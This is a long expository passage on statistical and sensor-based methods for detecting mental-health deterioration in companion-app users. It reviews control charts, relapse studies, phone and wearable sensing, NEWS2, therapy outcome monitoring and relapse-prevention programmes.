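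Each night also tends to resemble the one before. If the correlation between neighbouring nights is 0.3, E varies about 30% more than the formula assumes, and the chart raises false alarms as often as if L were 1.8 instead of 2.4. Smit and colleagues recommend charting daily averages when people answer several times a day, which removes much of this correlation. Dana has one session a night, so her analyst could widen the limit by 30% or chart weekly averages.

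### Restlessness before a relapse

The best evidence that these charts can give early warning comes from people who were stopping antidepressants. Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, studied 41 people who had recovered from depression. They used experience sampling, which means repeatedly asking people short questions about their present state. Participants rated how restless they felt five times a day for four months.

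The first 28 days served as each person's baseline. Smit and Snippe then ran an EWMA chart on the daily averages with λ = 0.1 and L = 2.56, settings they calculated would give a false alarm every 318 days on average. They counted a recurrence only if a person's depression score rose reliably, by the Reliable Change Index, and the rise either lasted three weeks or led to a change in treatment. Three raters also had to agree that the rise was clinically meaningful.

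| | Recurrence | Stayed well |
|---|---|---|
| Restlessness rose above the limit | 15 | 5 |
| It did not | 7 | 14 |

The alarm had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 74%. In 10 of the 15 people correctly flagged, it came at least a month before the recurrence, and in 12 at least a week before. Average restlessness at baseline did not differ between people who relapsed and people who stayed well, so only the change was informative. After a pilot study with seven patients, Smit and Snippe had published their analysis plan in advance, which makes the result more convincing than one from a search through many possible signals.

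Five false alarms among 19 people is close to the number expected from the settings. With an average of 318 days between false alarms, chance alone would set off up to about a quarter of the charts in three months. A higher L would have reduced false alarms but probably missed more recurrences.

Results would probably be worse in a companion app. More than half of these participants relapsed. Far fewer ordinary users would deteriorate, so a larger share of alarms would be false. Participants answered a median of 88% of the questions, and the researchers paid those who answered at least 80%. Smit and Snippe also excluded people with too little data, including those who relapsed within the first six weeks. They ran the charts on completed records, so nobody received a warning and the study can't show whether one would have helped.

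The method may have looked worse than it is because participants were already reducing their medication during the baseline. If someone's restlessness had begun to rise by then, the chart would have treated part of the rise as normal.

How early a warning comes also depends on which questions the app asks. Smit and colleagues charted the ratings of a man who was stopping antidepressants and relapsed around day 127 of a 239-day study. His restlessness ratings crossed the limit on day 51, but his ratings of feeling down did not stay above it until day 139. Dana's app asks only about her mood, which may be among the last things to change. A nightly question about restlessness would take her a few seconds to answer and might give an earlier warning.

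### Adjusting for weekends and bad days

Some variation has an obvious explanation. If Dana always talks longer on Sundays, a long Sunday session is not a sign of change, but in a chart that doesn't adjust for the day of the week, this variation counts as noise. Schreuder and colleagues tested whether accounting for such context makes real changes easier to detect.

The researchers simulated daily ratings of negative mood, with a 300-day baseline. Bad events raised the ratings by 0.5 to 1.5 SD on a fifth or a third of days, and weekends lowered them by 0.15 to 0.65 SD. At the start of monitoring, the researchers added a lasting rise of up to 1.5 SD to represent approaching depression. They compared the standard chart with two adjusted ones. The first used a separate average and SD for each kind of day, such as weekdays with a bad event. The second used a regression to predict each day's rating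 from its context, and charted the difference between the actual and predicted ratings.

Both adjusted charts gave earlier warnings than the standard chart without raising more false alarms. The warnings came between one and about 16 observations earlier, with the largest gain when context had a strong effect and the change in mood was small. Using separate averages and standard deviations worked slightly better than regression, though the two usually gave the same result.

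The advantage depended on accurate event records. When the researchers randomly changed 10% to 30% of them, false alarms came sooner. In a companion app, a language model would probably have to identify bad events from Dana's messages, and it would make mistakes. The calendar is much more reliable, so adjusting for weekends, holidays and known shift patterns is the safer improvement.

Adjusting for bad events can also hide a decline. The simulation assumed that depression does not make bad events more frequent. But someone who is becoming depressed may argue with friends or fall behind at work, so adjusting for every bad day would remove much of the decline from the chart. For example, adjusting Dana's mood for nights when she felt left out by her friends would be a mistake.

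Schreuder and colleagues also tried the charts on real data from the same man who relapsed around day 127. For most of the 12 feelings charted, the adjusted and standard charts gave warnings at about the same time. Charts that used separate averages and SDs detected a rise in suspicion 25 days earlier and a rise in loneliness that the other charts missed, but these warnings were brief.

### Critical slowing down

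Some researchers have hoped to detect trouble before the average changes. Their idea comes from the study of complex systems such as lakes and climates, which can shift abruptly from one stable state to another. As such a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, a phenomenon called critical slowing down.

When a person recovers more slowly from upsets, both the autocorrelation and the variance of their mood ratings should rise. Autocorrelation, the similarity between one rating and the next, should rise because each upset lasts longer. Variance should rise because the effects of successive upsets overlap and accumulate. In the simplest model, each day's deviation from normal is φ times the previous day's, plus a random disturbance. If φ is 0.3, only 3% of an upset remains after three days. If φ is 0.8, 51% remains. The variance is proportional to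 1/(1 − φ²), so it becomes about 2.5 times as large when φ rises from 0.3 to 0.8.

Early results were encouraging, but they came from very few people. *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down* describes earlier work in which these signals preceded one man's relapse. He appears to be the same man whose restlessness Smit and colleagues charted, so the two successes are not independent. *An investigation of the potential clinical utility* followed four people in remission and found a warning sign in the data of the one who relapsed.

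Larger studies have been less favourable. Bos, Schreuder and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder*, asked 20 patients to rate their feelings five times a day for four months. Eleven of them had a total of 15 abrupt shifts into mania or depression. When autocorrelation increased, the probability of a depressive shift rose from 36% to 46%, and that of a manic shift from 32% to 48%. Rising variance was less useful, and for depression it was worse than having no indicator. The absence of a signal was hardly informative either.

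Before every shift, at least one of the 17 feelings gave a signal, but this is weak evidence when so many feelings are checked. On average, autocorrelation rose in 4.5 feelings before a depressive shift and in 4.3 during periods without any shift. When a patient had two shifts, the feelings that gave a signal before the first often did not do so before the second. It would therefore be hard for an app to learn which signals are reliable for a particular user.

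*Anticipating Transitions in Mental Health in At-Risk Youths* followed 122 young people who rated their emotions daily for six months. Across different analyses, warning signals in these ratings had an average sensitivity of 26% and specificity of 75%. They therefore flagged about a quarter of the people whose mental health worsened abruptly and about the same share of those whose did not, which is no better than flagging people at random.

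Timing is another problem. *Early warning signals in psychopathology* suggests that signals may appear only several weeks before a shift in depression, but up to a year before one in interpersonal sensitivity. A warning with such uncertain timing would be hard to act on. Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024) review the evidence in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* and conclude that there is little support for using these signals in clinical psychology.

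The case for using these signals in companion apps is weaker still. The theory concerns abrupt shifts between stable states, but Dana's decline is gradual, so there may be no tipping point to detect. The signals can also appear in companion data for other reasons. If she writes fewer messages, her weekly rates become noisier, so their variance rises even if she feels the same. A monitor should track changes in her average level rather than critical slowing down, which is better left to research.

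### Irregular use, silence and updates

Most of these methods assume observations at regular intervals, but people use companion apps irregularly. With λ = 0.1, an observation loses half its weight after about seven more observations. That takes a week for someone who logs in every night and more than three weeks for someone who logs in twice a week. Charting weekly values solves this if the chart accounts for how much data each week contains.

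In one week in early February, the detector from the earlier example flagged 16% of Dana's 25 messages. In mid-May it flagged 17% of 500. Her normal rate is 8%. If her messages are independent, the February rate is 1.5 standard errors above normal and the May rate is 7.4. If her true rate also varies by three percentage points from week to week, these scores fall to 1.3 and 2.8. Charting the scores instead of the raw rates gives quiet weeks less weight than busy ones.

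A complete silence is harder to interpret. Dana may have stopped using the app because she feels better and is seeing her friends again, or because she can't get out of bed. Vazquez-Montes and colleagues warn that people with severe bipolar symptoms are less likely to answer questionnaires, so missing answers can be a sign of illness. They tried filling each gap with the person's last score, but repeating one high score can look like a sustained rise. Depression alarms rose from 395 to 777, while the share of episodes with a warning rose only from 33% to 40%.

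It is better to leave the gap empty, pause the chart and treat the silence as a separate signal, measured against the person's usual pattern. Someone who writes on 19 of every 101 days, like one user in the RealCompanion data, would have a silent week about 23% of the time by chance. For someone who writes six nights out of seven, a silent week is very unusual. Since the silence alone can't show whether that person is better or worse, the app should ask a short question about how things are going, without urging them to come back.

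A personal baseline is a poor guide for users who are already unwell when they start. Vazquez-Montes and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring that the eight baseline weeks contain no severe episode. An app can't require that, because some of its users may never go eight weeks without one. It should give the PHQ-8 at the start and respond to a score of 10 or more without waiting for the score to change.

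If a user starts unwell, recovers and later relapses to their original level, the chart will show nothing unusual. Early ratings of negative feelings can also be too high, even for people who are well, because people tend to report more of these feelings when a study begins. In Smit and Snippe's study, 11 of the 19 people who stayed well had a significant fall in restlessness after the baseline. The remedy is to set a new baseline after a long, stable improvement, but never after the user gets worse. The new baseline should cover at least a month, because a shorter one could consist mostly of unusually good days and lead to false alarms when the user returns to normal.

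Updates to the companion's model can shift everyone's numbers in the same week. Suppose a new version asks more questions, and the typical user's sessions lengthen by 6 minutes while Dana's lengthen by 14. Subtracting the typical change leaves 8 minutes, or 0.67 SD, that the update's general effect does not explain. This is like the weekend adjustment, except that the developer has to estimate the effect from other users because Dana's baseline predates the update. Releasing the new version to a random half of users first would give a better estimate.

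However, if an update makes everyone somewhat more dependent, subtracting the typical change removes that harm from every individual chart. The company therefore needs a separate chart that compares the typical user with the original baseline. If that chart raises an alarm, the company should review the update, because contacting users one by one would not fix the cause.

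## What phone and wearable data add

Dana can spend a whole weekend alone without mentioning it to her companion app. Her phone would still record signs of it, such as an unchanging location and no calls. Digital phenotyping means inferring a person's mental or physical state from data that phones and wearables collect, usually on location, movement, calls, screen use and sleep. Most of this data comes from passive sensing, which runs in the background and needs no input from the person.

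Passive sensing is appealing because isolation may never show up in what users type, as in the transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues coded.

### From coordinates to daily features

A phone's location record is a long list of coordinates, which an analyst has to turn into something meaningful. Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, started with 8.6 million positions from BipoSense, a year-long German study of people with bipolar disorder. They reduced these to three numbers per person per day:

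1. Keep one position per minute, and discard any jump that would require travelling faster than 300 km/h.
2. Fill each gap with the last known position, because the app saved power by recording a new position only when the phone moved.
3. Group nearby positions into places. A place is somewhere the person spent at least 20 minutes within about 100 metres, including at least 10 minutes in a row. This rule excludes roads the person often travels along.
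4. Count the places and the moves between them, and find the median time spent per place.

Suppose Dana stays at home until 11:00 one Saturday in January, sits in a café from 11:30 to 13:00, visits a friend from 13:20 to 17:00 and is home by 17:20. Her day has three places, three moves and a median of 220 minutes per place (the middle value of 90, 220 and 1,060). If she stays home all day on a Saturday in June, that day has one place, no moves and a median of 1,440 minutes.

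The June figures could also mean that she had flu or that friends visited her. Filling the gaps in the data adds another ambiguity, because a phone left at home looks like a day indoors. Call logs measure social contact more directly, and BipoSense recorded how many different people each participant spoke to by phone. But its participants joined between 2014 and 2016, and call logs miss people who keep in touch through messaging apps.

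### The BipoSense study

Bipolar disorder involves episodes of depression and of mania (unusually high mood and energy) or its milder form, hypomania. BipoSense enrolled 31 people with at least three episodes in the previous five years. A psychologist interviewed them every two weeks to date the start of each episode, and participants recorded their mood and sleep in a phone diary every evening. They received €35 a month and completed 97% of interviews and 89% of diary entries. Their phones supplied data on 99% of days.

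Guth and colleagues analysed 28 of these people over 10,213 days, which included 26 depressive episodes and 20 manic or hypomanic ones. They ran an EWMA chart on each location measure, using a 28-day baseline from when the person was well. No measure reached 70% on both sensitivity and specificity. The researchers' minimum for clinical use was to detect half of all episodes while leaving 95% of well days unflagged. No measure met that minimum, even after they tuned the charts on the same data.

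That minimum would be too lenient for a companion app, because a daily specificity of 95% allows false alarms on about 18 days a year for a user who is well.

Guth and colleagues also compared well days with the days before and during episodes. Only two of 27 comparisons were significant after correction for the number of tests. Both concerned time spent at each place, one in the first week of mania and the other from the third week of depression, so neither could have given advance warning.

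More conventional phone measures did no better. In *Predicting depressive and manic episodes in patients with bipolar disorder*, Ludwig, Bittendorf and colleagues (2025) ran control charts on passive data from the same cohort and could not reliably detect episodes or the weeks before them. Participants' own mood ratings were better at identifying episodes that had already begun, but they also gave limited warning beforehand. Limits set for each person did not outperform standard clinical cutoffs, which fits what Vazquez-Montes and colleagues found with weekly questionnaires.

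The results may be poor partly because people's behaviour before depression was not simply a milder version of their behaviour during it. The table below combines Guth and colleagues' results with two other analyses of the cohort. *Early warning signals of bipolar relapse* (Ludwig, Bittendorf and colleagues, 2025) examined the two weeks before each episode, and *Investigating behavioral inertia in passively sensed smartphone parameters to differentiate affective episodes* (Langner, Bittendorf and colleagues, 2026) examined the episodes themselves.

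| Measure | In the two weeks before depression | During depression |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled slowly, such as on foot | Higher in both weeks | Higher in the first week |
| Steps | No reliable change | Lower in the second week |
| Hours of sleep, from the diary | Higher in the earlier week | Lower from the third week |
| Different people spoken to by phone | No reliable change | Lower from the third week |
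| Time spent at each place | No reliable change | Higher from the third week |

A monitor that warned only when Dana moved less could therefore miss the weeks when a warning would be most useful. Ludwig and colleagues suggest that a house move or work trip might cause both the extra walking and the stress that triggers an episode, but they had no data on why people walked more. The drop in phone contacts, the clearest sign of withdrawal, began only in the third week of depression. It also fell just short of statistical significance when Langner and colleagues accounted for how closely each day resembled the one before.

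Some BipoSense figures overstate how well the models predict episodes. *Early warning signals of bipolar relapse* reports AUCs of 0.85 to 0.88 for distinguishing pre-episode weeks from well days, similar to the Ash model's result. But the statistical models included a separate term for each participant, so they could score well partly by learning who had episodes often and who never did. An app would not have this information about a new user. Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that their models are "not truly predictive", and none met the clinical minimum.

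Sleep diaries gave little warning of depression in people with bipolar disorder. Ulrichsen, Mühlbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Can Sleep Parameters Predict Upcoming Mood Episodes in Bipolar Disorder?*, found that participants woke later than usual in the last week before an episode, but this could be chance given the number of tests. In the week before that, participants averaged 7.93 hours of sleep, only about four minutes more than when they were well. Ludwig and colleagues found longer sleep in that earlier week when they used 14-day averages of the same diaries, so the result depends on how the analyst processes the data. Sleep duration and waking time also varied more before depression, which may be a more useful signal than the averages.

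Location was more informative before mania. Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026), in *Green space exposure predicts manic episodes in bipolar disorder*, combined the GPS records with satellite images. Before manic or hypomanic episodes, participants had less greenery around them than usual, and the amount varied more. Neither measure changed reliably before depression, which is the greater concern for Dana. Even for mania, the predictions gave too many false alarms or missed too many episodes for clinical use.

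All these analyses use the same small group of people, so they do not independently confirm one another. Their results may also understate how well sensors could work for Dana, whose decline lasts for months. Some people with bipolar disorder describe switching into an episode overnight, which would leave nothing to detect in advance.

### Combining sensors

Several weak signals may be more informative together than any one alone. *Personalized Early Detection of Depression Onset Using Multivariate Mobile Passive Sensing* reports a test of this idea with 82 college students, followed for up to four years. About 26 of them developed elevated depressive symptoms. Charts of single measures did poorly. The researchers then used principal component analysis to condense many related measures into a few composite scores, and charted those. This method had a sensitivity of 81% to 85%, and up to 76%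 of the alerts came before symptoms rose.

The method probably also gave many false alarms. The researchers report a Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, of 0.39 to 0.42. If they counted each student once, this implies a specificity of about 60%, so about 22 of the 56 students who stayed well would have received an alert. In Smit and Snippe's study, the restlessness ratings, which came from one question asked five times a day, had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 74%. The two groups are too different for a strict comparison, but the ratings did about as well overall as a phone's full set of sensors.

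A systematic review, *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression* (2025), is more favourable. It concludes that all the studies it covers showed potential, and identifies sleep, calls, steps and GPS as promising. In one study, five sleep measures were related to worsening depression over the following two weeks. But a significant association across a group can be far too weak to predict what will happen to one person. Some results also come from small samples. Guth and colleagues cite a study that detected depressive symptoms in bipolar disorder from location data with 85% accuracy, but it followed only 22 patients and 14 healthy people for three months.

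Good results may also come from detecting current symptoms, which is easier than predicting future ones. Neuroscience News' *Fitness Trackers Detect Mood Episodes in Bipolar Disorder with High Accuracy* describes a nine-month study of 54 adults who wore Fitbits. The study's models used two weeks of data to classify whether a person had symptoms during those same two weeks. *Changes in sleep can signal hypomanic episodes days before they begin* (Dolan, 2025) describes a year-long study that used wearables and self-reports to predict hypomania, but at most three days ahead.

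Better prediction may not improve people's health. Guth and colleagues write that digital phenotyping has yet to show a meaningful effect on the course of bipolar disorder. Members of their group have run an 18-month randomised trial of phone monitoring that includes a system for predicting episodes.

### The slow rise before a schizophrenia relapse

Symptoms can build up very slowly before a relapse. In *mHealth-Assisted Detection of Precursors to Relapse in Schizophrenia*, Buck, Hallgren and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from people with schizophrenia and related disorders, who were sent ten questions on study phones three times a week for a year. Of 61 participants, 20 had a total of 27 relapses, most of which led to a hospital stay. Over the 100 days before a relapse, hallucinations and fears of being harmed by others rose by about 0.05 standard deviations a week. The phones also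 collected sensor data, but these results come only from the participants' answers.

A rise of 0.05 standard deviations a week adds up to about 0.7 over 100 days, or 0.3 to 0.4 points on the study's 0-to-3 scale. Low mood and anxiety, which would be more relevant to Dana, rose by about 0.04 a week, but those trends were not statistically significant.

A detector would have trouble catching such a slow rise in time. Suppose one person's answers ordinarily vary by one standard deviation, and an analyst charts them with the earlier EWMA settings (λ = 0.1 and L = 2.4). If the person answers three times a week, each answer is on average only 0.017 standard deviations higher than the last. If we ignore random variation, the chart raises an alarm at the 42nd answer, 98 days into the rise and two days before the relapse. With daily answers, the alarm comes on day 87, which leaves 13 days to respond.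 But daily answers increase false alarms from about one every 2.4 years to one a year.

When a straight line is fitted to 100 days of one person's answers, at three answers a week, a slope of 0.05 is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so such a rise could easily appear by chance. Buck and colleagues could detect a rise this small because they combined data from 27 relapses. To detect one in a single user, an app would need a fixed baseline, daily answers and preferably several related questions, so that some of the random error cancels out.

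The average slope may not describe any particular person. If many participants each got worse suddenly, some eight weeks before a relapse and others at different times up to two weeks before, their average would look like a gradual slope. Some relapses may therefore be easier to detect than this calculation suggests, while others may come without warning.

### GLOBEM and OAK-Mind

A model trained on one group of people may not work for another. Researchers can test this with GLOBEM, which contains phone and wearable data from 497 students in four annual ten-week studies. Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *OAK-Mind* that how well depression detectors performed on GLOBEM depended heavily on whether researchers tested them within one dataset or across several. They also cite a study in which GPS-based prediction worked much less well in a large, varied sample than in a small group of students.

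Models fail to transfer partly because the same behaviour can mean different things in different settings. Staying at home all week may be a sign of withdrawal during an ordinary term, but nearly everyone does it during a lockdown. *Using Wearable Data to Detect Depression in a Cross-Population Study* likewise advises researchers to consider factors specific to each site. A companion app has users of many ages and occupations, so a model trained on students could misread a hospital porter who works nights.

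OAK-Mind, built by Ji and colleagues, uses a general language model to judge whether a person's depression or anxiety has improved, stayed the same or worsened, without training the model on any particular group. The model receives the person's first questionnaire score, two weeks of sensor data from before that questionnaire, and two weeks from at least 50 days later. Four copies of the model, called agents, each receive a short summary of relevant research and compare the two periods for one type of behaviour: sleep, physical activity, movement between places or phone use. Another agent combines their findings, and a final one estimates how the person would now answer the questionnaire.

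Ji and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 124 people from GLOBEM and 40 from College Experience, another student dataset. The table shows how often each method was right.

| Dataset and outcome | Always answering "stable" | Best trained model | OAK-Mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBEM, depression | 45% | 47% | 56% |
| GLOBEM, anxiety | 42% | 44% | 45% |
| College Experience, depression | 40% | 48% | 52% |
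| College Experience, anxiety | 35% | 47% | 48% |

OAK-Mind had the highest accuracy on every task without any training examples, but it was still wrong about half the time. The differences are also uncertain. With 124 people, the 95% interval around 56% runs from about 47% to 65%, and 40 people are too few to distinguish 52% from 48%.

These results do not show how much the sensor data contributed, because OAK-Mind and the trained models all received the first questionnaire score as well, and Ji and colleagues did not test a version that used only this score. The first score alone helps predict how a person's score will change. Someone who scores 0 can't improve, and someone with a very high score is more likely to improve than to get worse.

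The test also differed from real monitoring. It counted any one-point change on a two-question scale as improvement or worsening, though a change that small may not matter clinically. It also included only people with complete sensor data for both periods, which excludes people who stop charging their watch when they become depressed.

### Whether a companion provider should collect phone data

A provider already has Dana's conversations and usage records, and can ask her questions. Collecting phone data as well would be justified only if it helped identify people whose decline these sources miss. None of the studies described here tested whether it does so among companion users.

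In BipoSense, phone data was available on 99% of days, compared with 89% for the diary, and the gap would probably be wider among unpaid users. Phone data could also help because people may not notice that they are getting worse. Ludwig and colleagues cite research in which 28% to 50% of people with bipolar disorder did not recognise the warning signs before a recurrence. Phone data could also reveal a change in someone who has stopped answering questions.

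A simple question often measures the outcome more directly than phone or wearable data. If the app asks Dana on how many days she saw friends or family that week, her answer will include days when a friend visited her at home, which her location can't show. Schreuder and colleagues cite several studies in which people reported on themselves daily for months or even a year, so a weekly question is a modest request. If Dana is still awake and chatting at 2 a.m., the app's own records show that without a sleep tracker.

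Phone data would also expose far more of her life than her answer to that question, and Guth and colleagues warn that raw GPS data can't be fully anonymised. The likely gain is too small and uncertain to justify collecting phone data from every user. To test whether it helps, a provider could ask volunteers to share only daily totals, such as steps and places visited, and to complete the PHQ-8 and a measure of social contact each month. It should extend the collection only if adding those totals identifies more of the people who get worse without increasing false alarms.

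## Clinical early-warning scores and how they turn signals into action

Longer sessions, fewer mentions of friends, lower mood and fewer steps are each weak evidence that Dana is getting worse. Hospital staff have a similar problem with vital signs. A pulse of 104 or a temperature of 38.3°C is common on a ward and often harmless, but a patient who has both and is breathing fast may have a dangerous infection. Early-warning scores assign points to each measurement based on how far it is from normal, and the total determines how staff are required to respond.

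### NEWS2

The best-known clinical early-warning score is the second version of Britain's National Early Warning Score, set out in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). According to *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues, 2025), the score is the standard way to detect deterioration early in UK clinical settings and is also used in other countries.

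Staff take six measurements and note whether the patient needs extra oxygen. The last column of the table shows the scores for Omar, a hypothetical 68-year-old patient who had bowel surgery two days ago.

| Measure | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Omar at 6 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more | 22 (2 points) |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less | 95% (1) |
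| Extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – | No (0) |
| Systolic blood pressure, mmHg | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more | 108 (1) |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more | 104 (1) |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused or not fully responsive | Alert (0) |
| Temperature, °C | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 38.3 (1) |

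Omar scores 6, although none of his readings is extreme. This total determines how soon staff must measure him again and who must see him.

| Score | Next measurements | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Continue routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | At least every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to do more |
| 3 on any one measure | At least hourly | The ward's medical team reviews the patient urgently |
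| 5–6 | At least hourly | A clinician skilled in acute illness assesses the patient urgently |
| 7 or more | Continuous | A team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment and considers a transfer to intensive care or a similar unit |

The nurse must therefore tell the medical team at once and ask for an urgent assessment. Because Omar has just had surgery, the team should also consider sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If he needs extra oxygen an hour later and his other readings stay the same, his score rises to 8 and the emergency team comes.

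Adding up points across readings catches patients like Omar, whom a rule about single readings would miss. The Royal College of Physicians notes that a patient could score 12 without any extreme reading. In a study of 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, 5.5% of those whose first score was 0 to 4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% at 5 or 6 and 27.6% at 9 or more.

The points are partly a matter of judgement, because the score's developers started from the weights in older scores and adjusted them by clinical opinion. They then set the thresholds by checking how often each total would raise an alert and how well it predicted deaths in hospital. In a typical large hospital, about 20% of all sets of readings may score 5 or more. A ward can manage this because staff are already there. A companion app that flagged 20% of its users each week would produce 200,000 alerts a week for every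 million users.

NEWS2 compares most patients with the same normal ranges, and Riccalton and colleagues list this reliance on "normal" values among its limitations. The one important exception is for people with chronic lung disease whose target oxygen saturation is 88–92%. A reading of 90% would give them 3 points on the ordinary scale, so the 2017 version added a separate scale on which it scores 0. This is a rough version of a personal baseline, which a score for companion users would need for almost every signal.

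Staff should not use NEWS2 for children under 16 or pregnant patients, whose bodies respond differently to illness. A clinician who is worried about a patient should call for help whatever the score. The evidence that NEWS2 identifies patients at high risk is stronger than the evidence that using it saves lives. The Royal College of Physicians reports early signs of better outcomes in hospitals that have adopted it, but calls for more research.

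### Routine outcome monitoring in therapy

Routine outcome monitoring in psychotherapy is closer to what Dana would need, because it follows people for weeks or months through their own answers. The client regularly fills in a short questionnaire, often before every session, and the therapist gets a warning if the client is doing worse than expected.

One of the two most studied systems uses the OQ-45, a questionnaire that Lambert (2015) describes in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System*. It takes about five minutes, and its 45 questions cover symptoms, relationships and functioning at work or at home over the past week. Each answer scores 0 to 4, so the total runs from 0 to 180, and higher scores mean more distress.

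The software compares the client's score with an expected recovery curve, which shows how similar clients had progressed by the same point in therapy. Suppose a client starts at 80 and scores 85 at the fifth session, when similar clients average 70. He is only 5 points worse than when he started, well short of the 14 points that count as reliable change on this questionnaire. But he is 15 points behind the curve, so the system can warn his therapist before his decline reaches that threshold.

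The Trier Treatment Navigator, a German system described by Barkham, De Jong and colleagues (2023) in *Routine Outcome Monitoring (ROM) and Feedback*, builds the curve from the past patients who most resemble the new one. It also sets a failure boundary, and a score that crosses it triggers a warning. In their example, a patient crossed the boundary at session 9. A second questionnaire then showed problems with the patient's motivation and with the relationship between patient and therapist, which gave the therapist something specific to work on.

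Without help, therapists rarely spot clients who will end therapy worse off. Lambert describes a study in which 40 therapists predicted which of their 550 clients would do so. They named only three and were right about one. Forty clients ended therapy worse off, and an algorithm identified 36 of them.

That is a sensitivity of 90%, but Lambert does not give the number of false alarms in this study. He writes that 20% to 40% of clients generally go off track. If the algorithm flagged 20% of these 550 people, about a third of its warnings would have been correct.

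Warnings appear to prevent less deterioration than their accuracy might suggest. The largest meta-analysis, *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021), covers 58 studies with 21,699 patients. In the 26 studies that reported deterioration, an average of 5.4% of patients got worse without feedback and 4.6% with it. This difference was not quite statistically significant (odds ratio 1.16 in favour of feedback, 95% interval 0.99 to 1.35). If it is real, feedback prevents about one case of deterioration for every 125 patients. Feedback also reduced symptoms slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations.

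Lambert reports a much larger effect among at-risk clients. In a pooled analysis of his group's studies, 20.1% of these clients deteriorated in ordinary therapy, compared with 5.5% when therapists received both warnings and clinical support tools. Like the second questionnaire in the Trier example, these tools help a therapist find out what is going wrong. Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the system, and most of those studies took place in one university counselling centre. De Jong and colleagues found smaller benefits for off-track clients across a wider range of studies, though support tools again seemed to help. Symptoms improved by 0.36 standard deviations with the tools, compared with 0.12 for expected recovery curves alone and 0.04 for raw scores. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* reports that estimates for off-track clients range from 0.17 to 0.53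 across meta-analyses.

Training may matter as well. In studies that trained therapists to use the system, the odds ratio for deterioration was 1.28 in favour of feedback. Without training it was 0.81, so slightly more patients got worse with feedback, although this could be chance. De Jong and colleagues also cite a trial in which only half the therapists used the feedback, and only those therapists' patients benefited.

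They also found that the benefit of feedback was 0.19 standard deviations when the questionnaire that produced the feedback also measured the outcome, but 0.08 when researchers measured the outcome with a separate one. This may be because patients and therapists come to focus on the questions they see every week. A companion AI provider should therefore evaluate its monitor with a measure that doesn't also trigger the alerts.

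The expected recovery curve itself would not transfer easily to Dana. Therapy clients are expected to improve, so a lack of improvement can be a warning sign, but Dana is not in treatment and there is no reason to expect her to improve. To build a curve for her, a provider would need outcome scores from thousands of similar users over many months. Until then, her own baseline is the best available comparison.

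### ITAREPS and ILIA

*The Information Technology Aided Relapse Prevention Programme in Schizophrenia* (Španiel, Vohlídka and colleagues, 2008) describes ITAREPS, a Czech programme for people with schizophrenia and related disorders that links a score to one specific medical action. Each week, the patient and, where possible, a family member receive a text message asking them to answer ten questions about early warning signs. If the total score passes a threshold, the system emails the patient's psychiatrist, who is supposed to raise the dose of antipsychotic medication by 20% within 24 hours.

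In early results, the 73 patients had 14 hospital admissions after joining the programme, compared with 60 over an equal period beforehand. But there was no control group, and people often join such programmes after a bad spell, so their admissions would probably have fallen anyway.

A randomised trial then compared 75 patients in the programme with 71 controls. *Effectiveness of the information technology-aided program of relapse prevention in schizophrenia (ITAREPS)* (2012) reports that the two groups did not differ in how long patients stayed out of hospital over 12 months. The psychiatrists did not raise the dose after 61% of alerts. According to *Early Signs Monitoring to Prevent Relapse in Psychosis*, this was largely because the instruction to raise it conflicted with their clinical judgement.

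The trial's researchers also compared the 25 patients whose psychiatrists had followed the rules with 70 who had received no intervention, and found a nine-fold lower risk of hospitalisation. They chose this comparison after seeing the main result, and it loses the benefit of randomisation. Psychiatrists who followed the rules may have given better care in other ways, or had patients who were easier to treat. The trial therefore can't show whether the score or the response to it failed.

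In a later Japanese trial, nurses reviewed the warning signs, and the psychiatrists followed the protocol more often. In *The ILIA study*, Hiller, Emde and colleagues (2025) report that the programme reduced hospitalisations by up to 60% in that trial, but they expect the true effect to be smaller.

Hiller and colleagues designed ILIA, a trial of an app-based version with 110 outpatients at eight German hospitals. Patients in the app group answer ten questions a week for a year. Nine cover sleep, appetite, concentration, anxiety, paranoia, restlessness, energy, everyday problems and hearing voices. Each patient chooses the tenth, so it can cover a warning sign particular to them.

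If the answers pass a threshold, the patient enters an alert state for at least three weeks. During this time, the app asks the questions twice a week and uses a more sensitive rule to detect further worsening. If it detects any, the three weeks restart. Both patient and clinician receive the alert and should speak promptly. Unlike ITAREPS, ILIA doesn't prescribe a treatment. The patient and clinician might agree to change the medication, work on sleep or do nothing, and the clinician records the decision. The clinician also gets an email if a patient misses two questionnaires in a row.

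The protocol appeared in August 2025, before any results. The main outcome is whether a patient needs hospital-level psychiatric care at least once during the year. The trial is designed to have a good chance of detecting an effect that is moderate by the researchers' statistical measure but large in practice. If 40% of the control group were admitted, an effect of that size would mean that about 13% of the app group were. The trial could easily miss a smaller but still worthwhile benefit.

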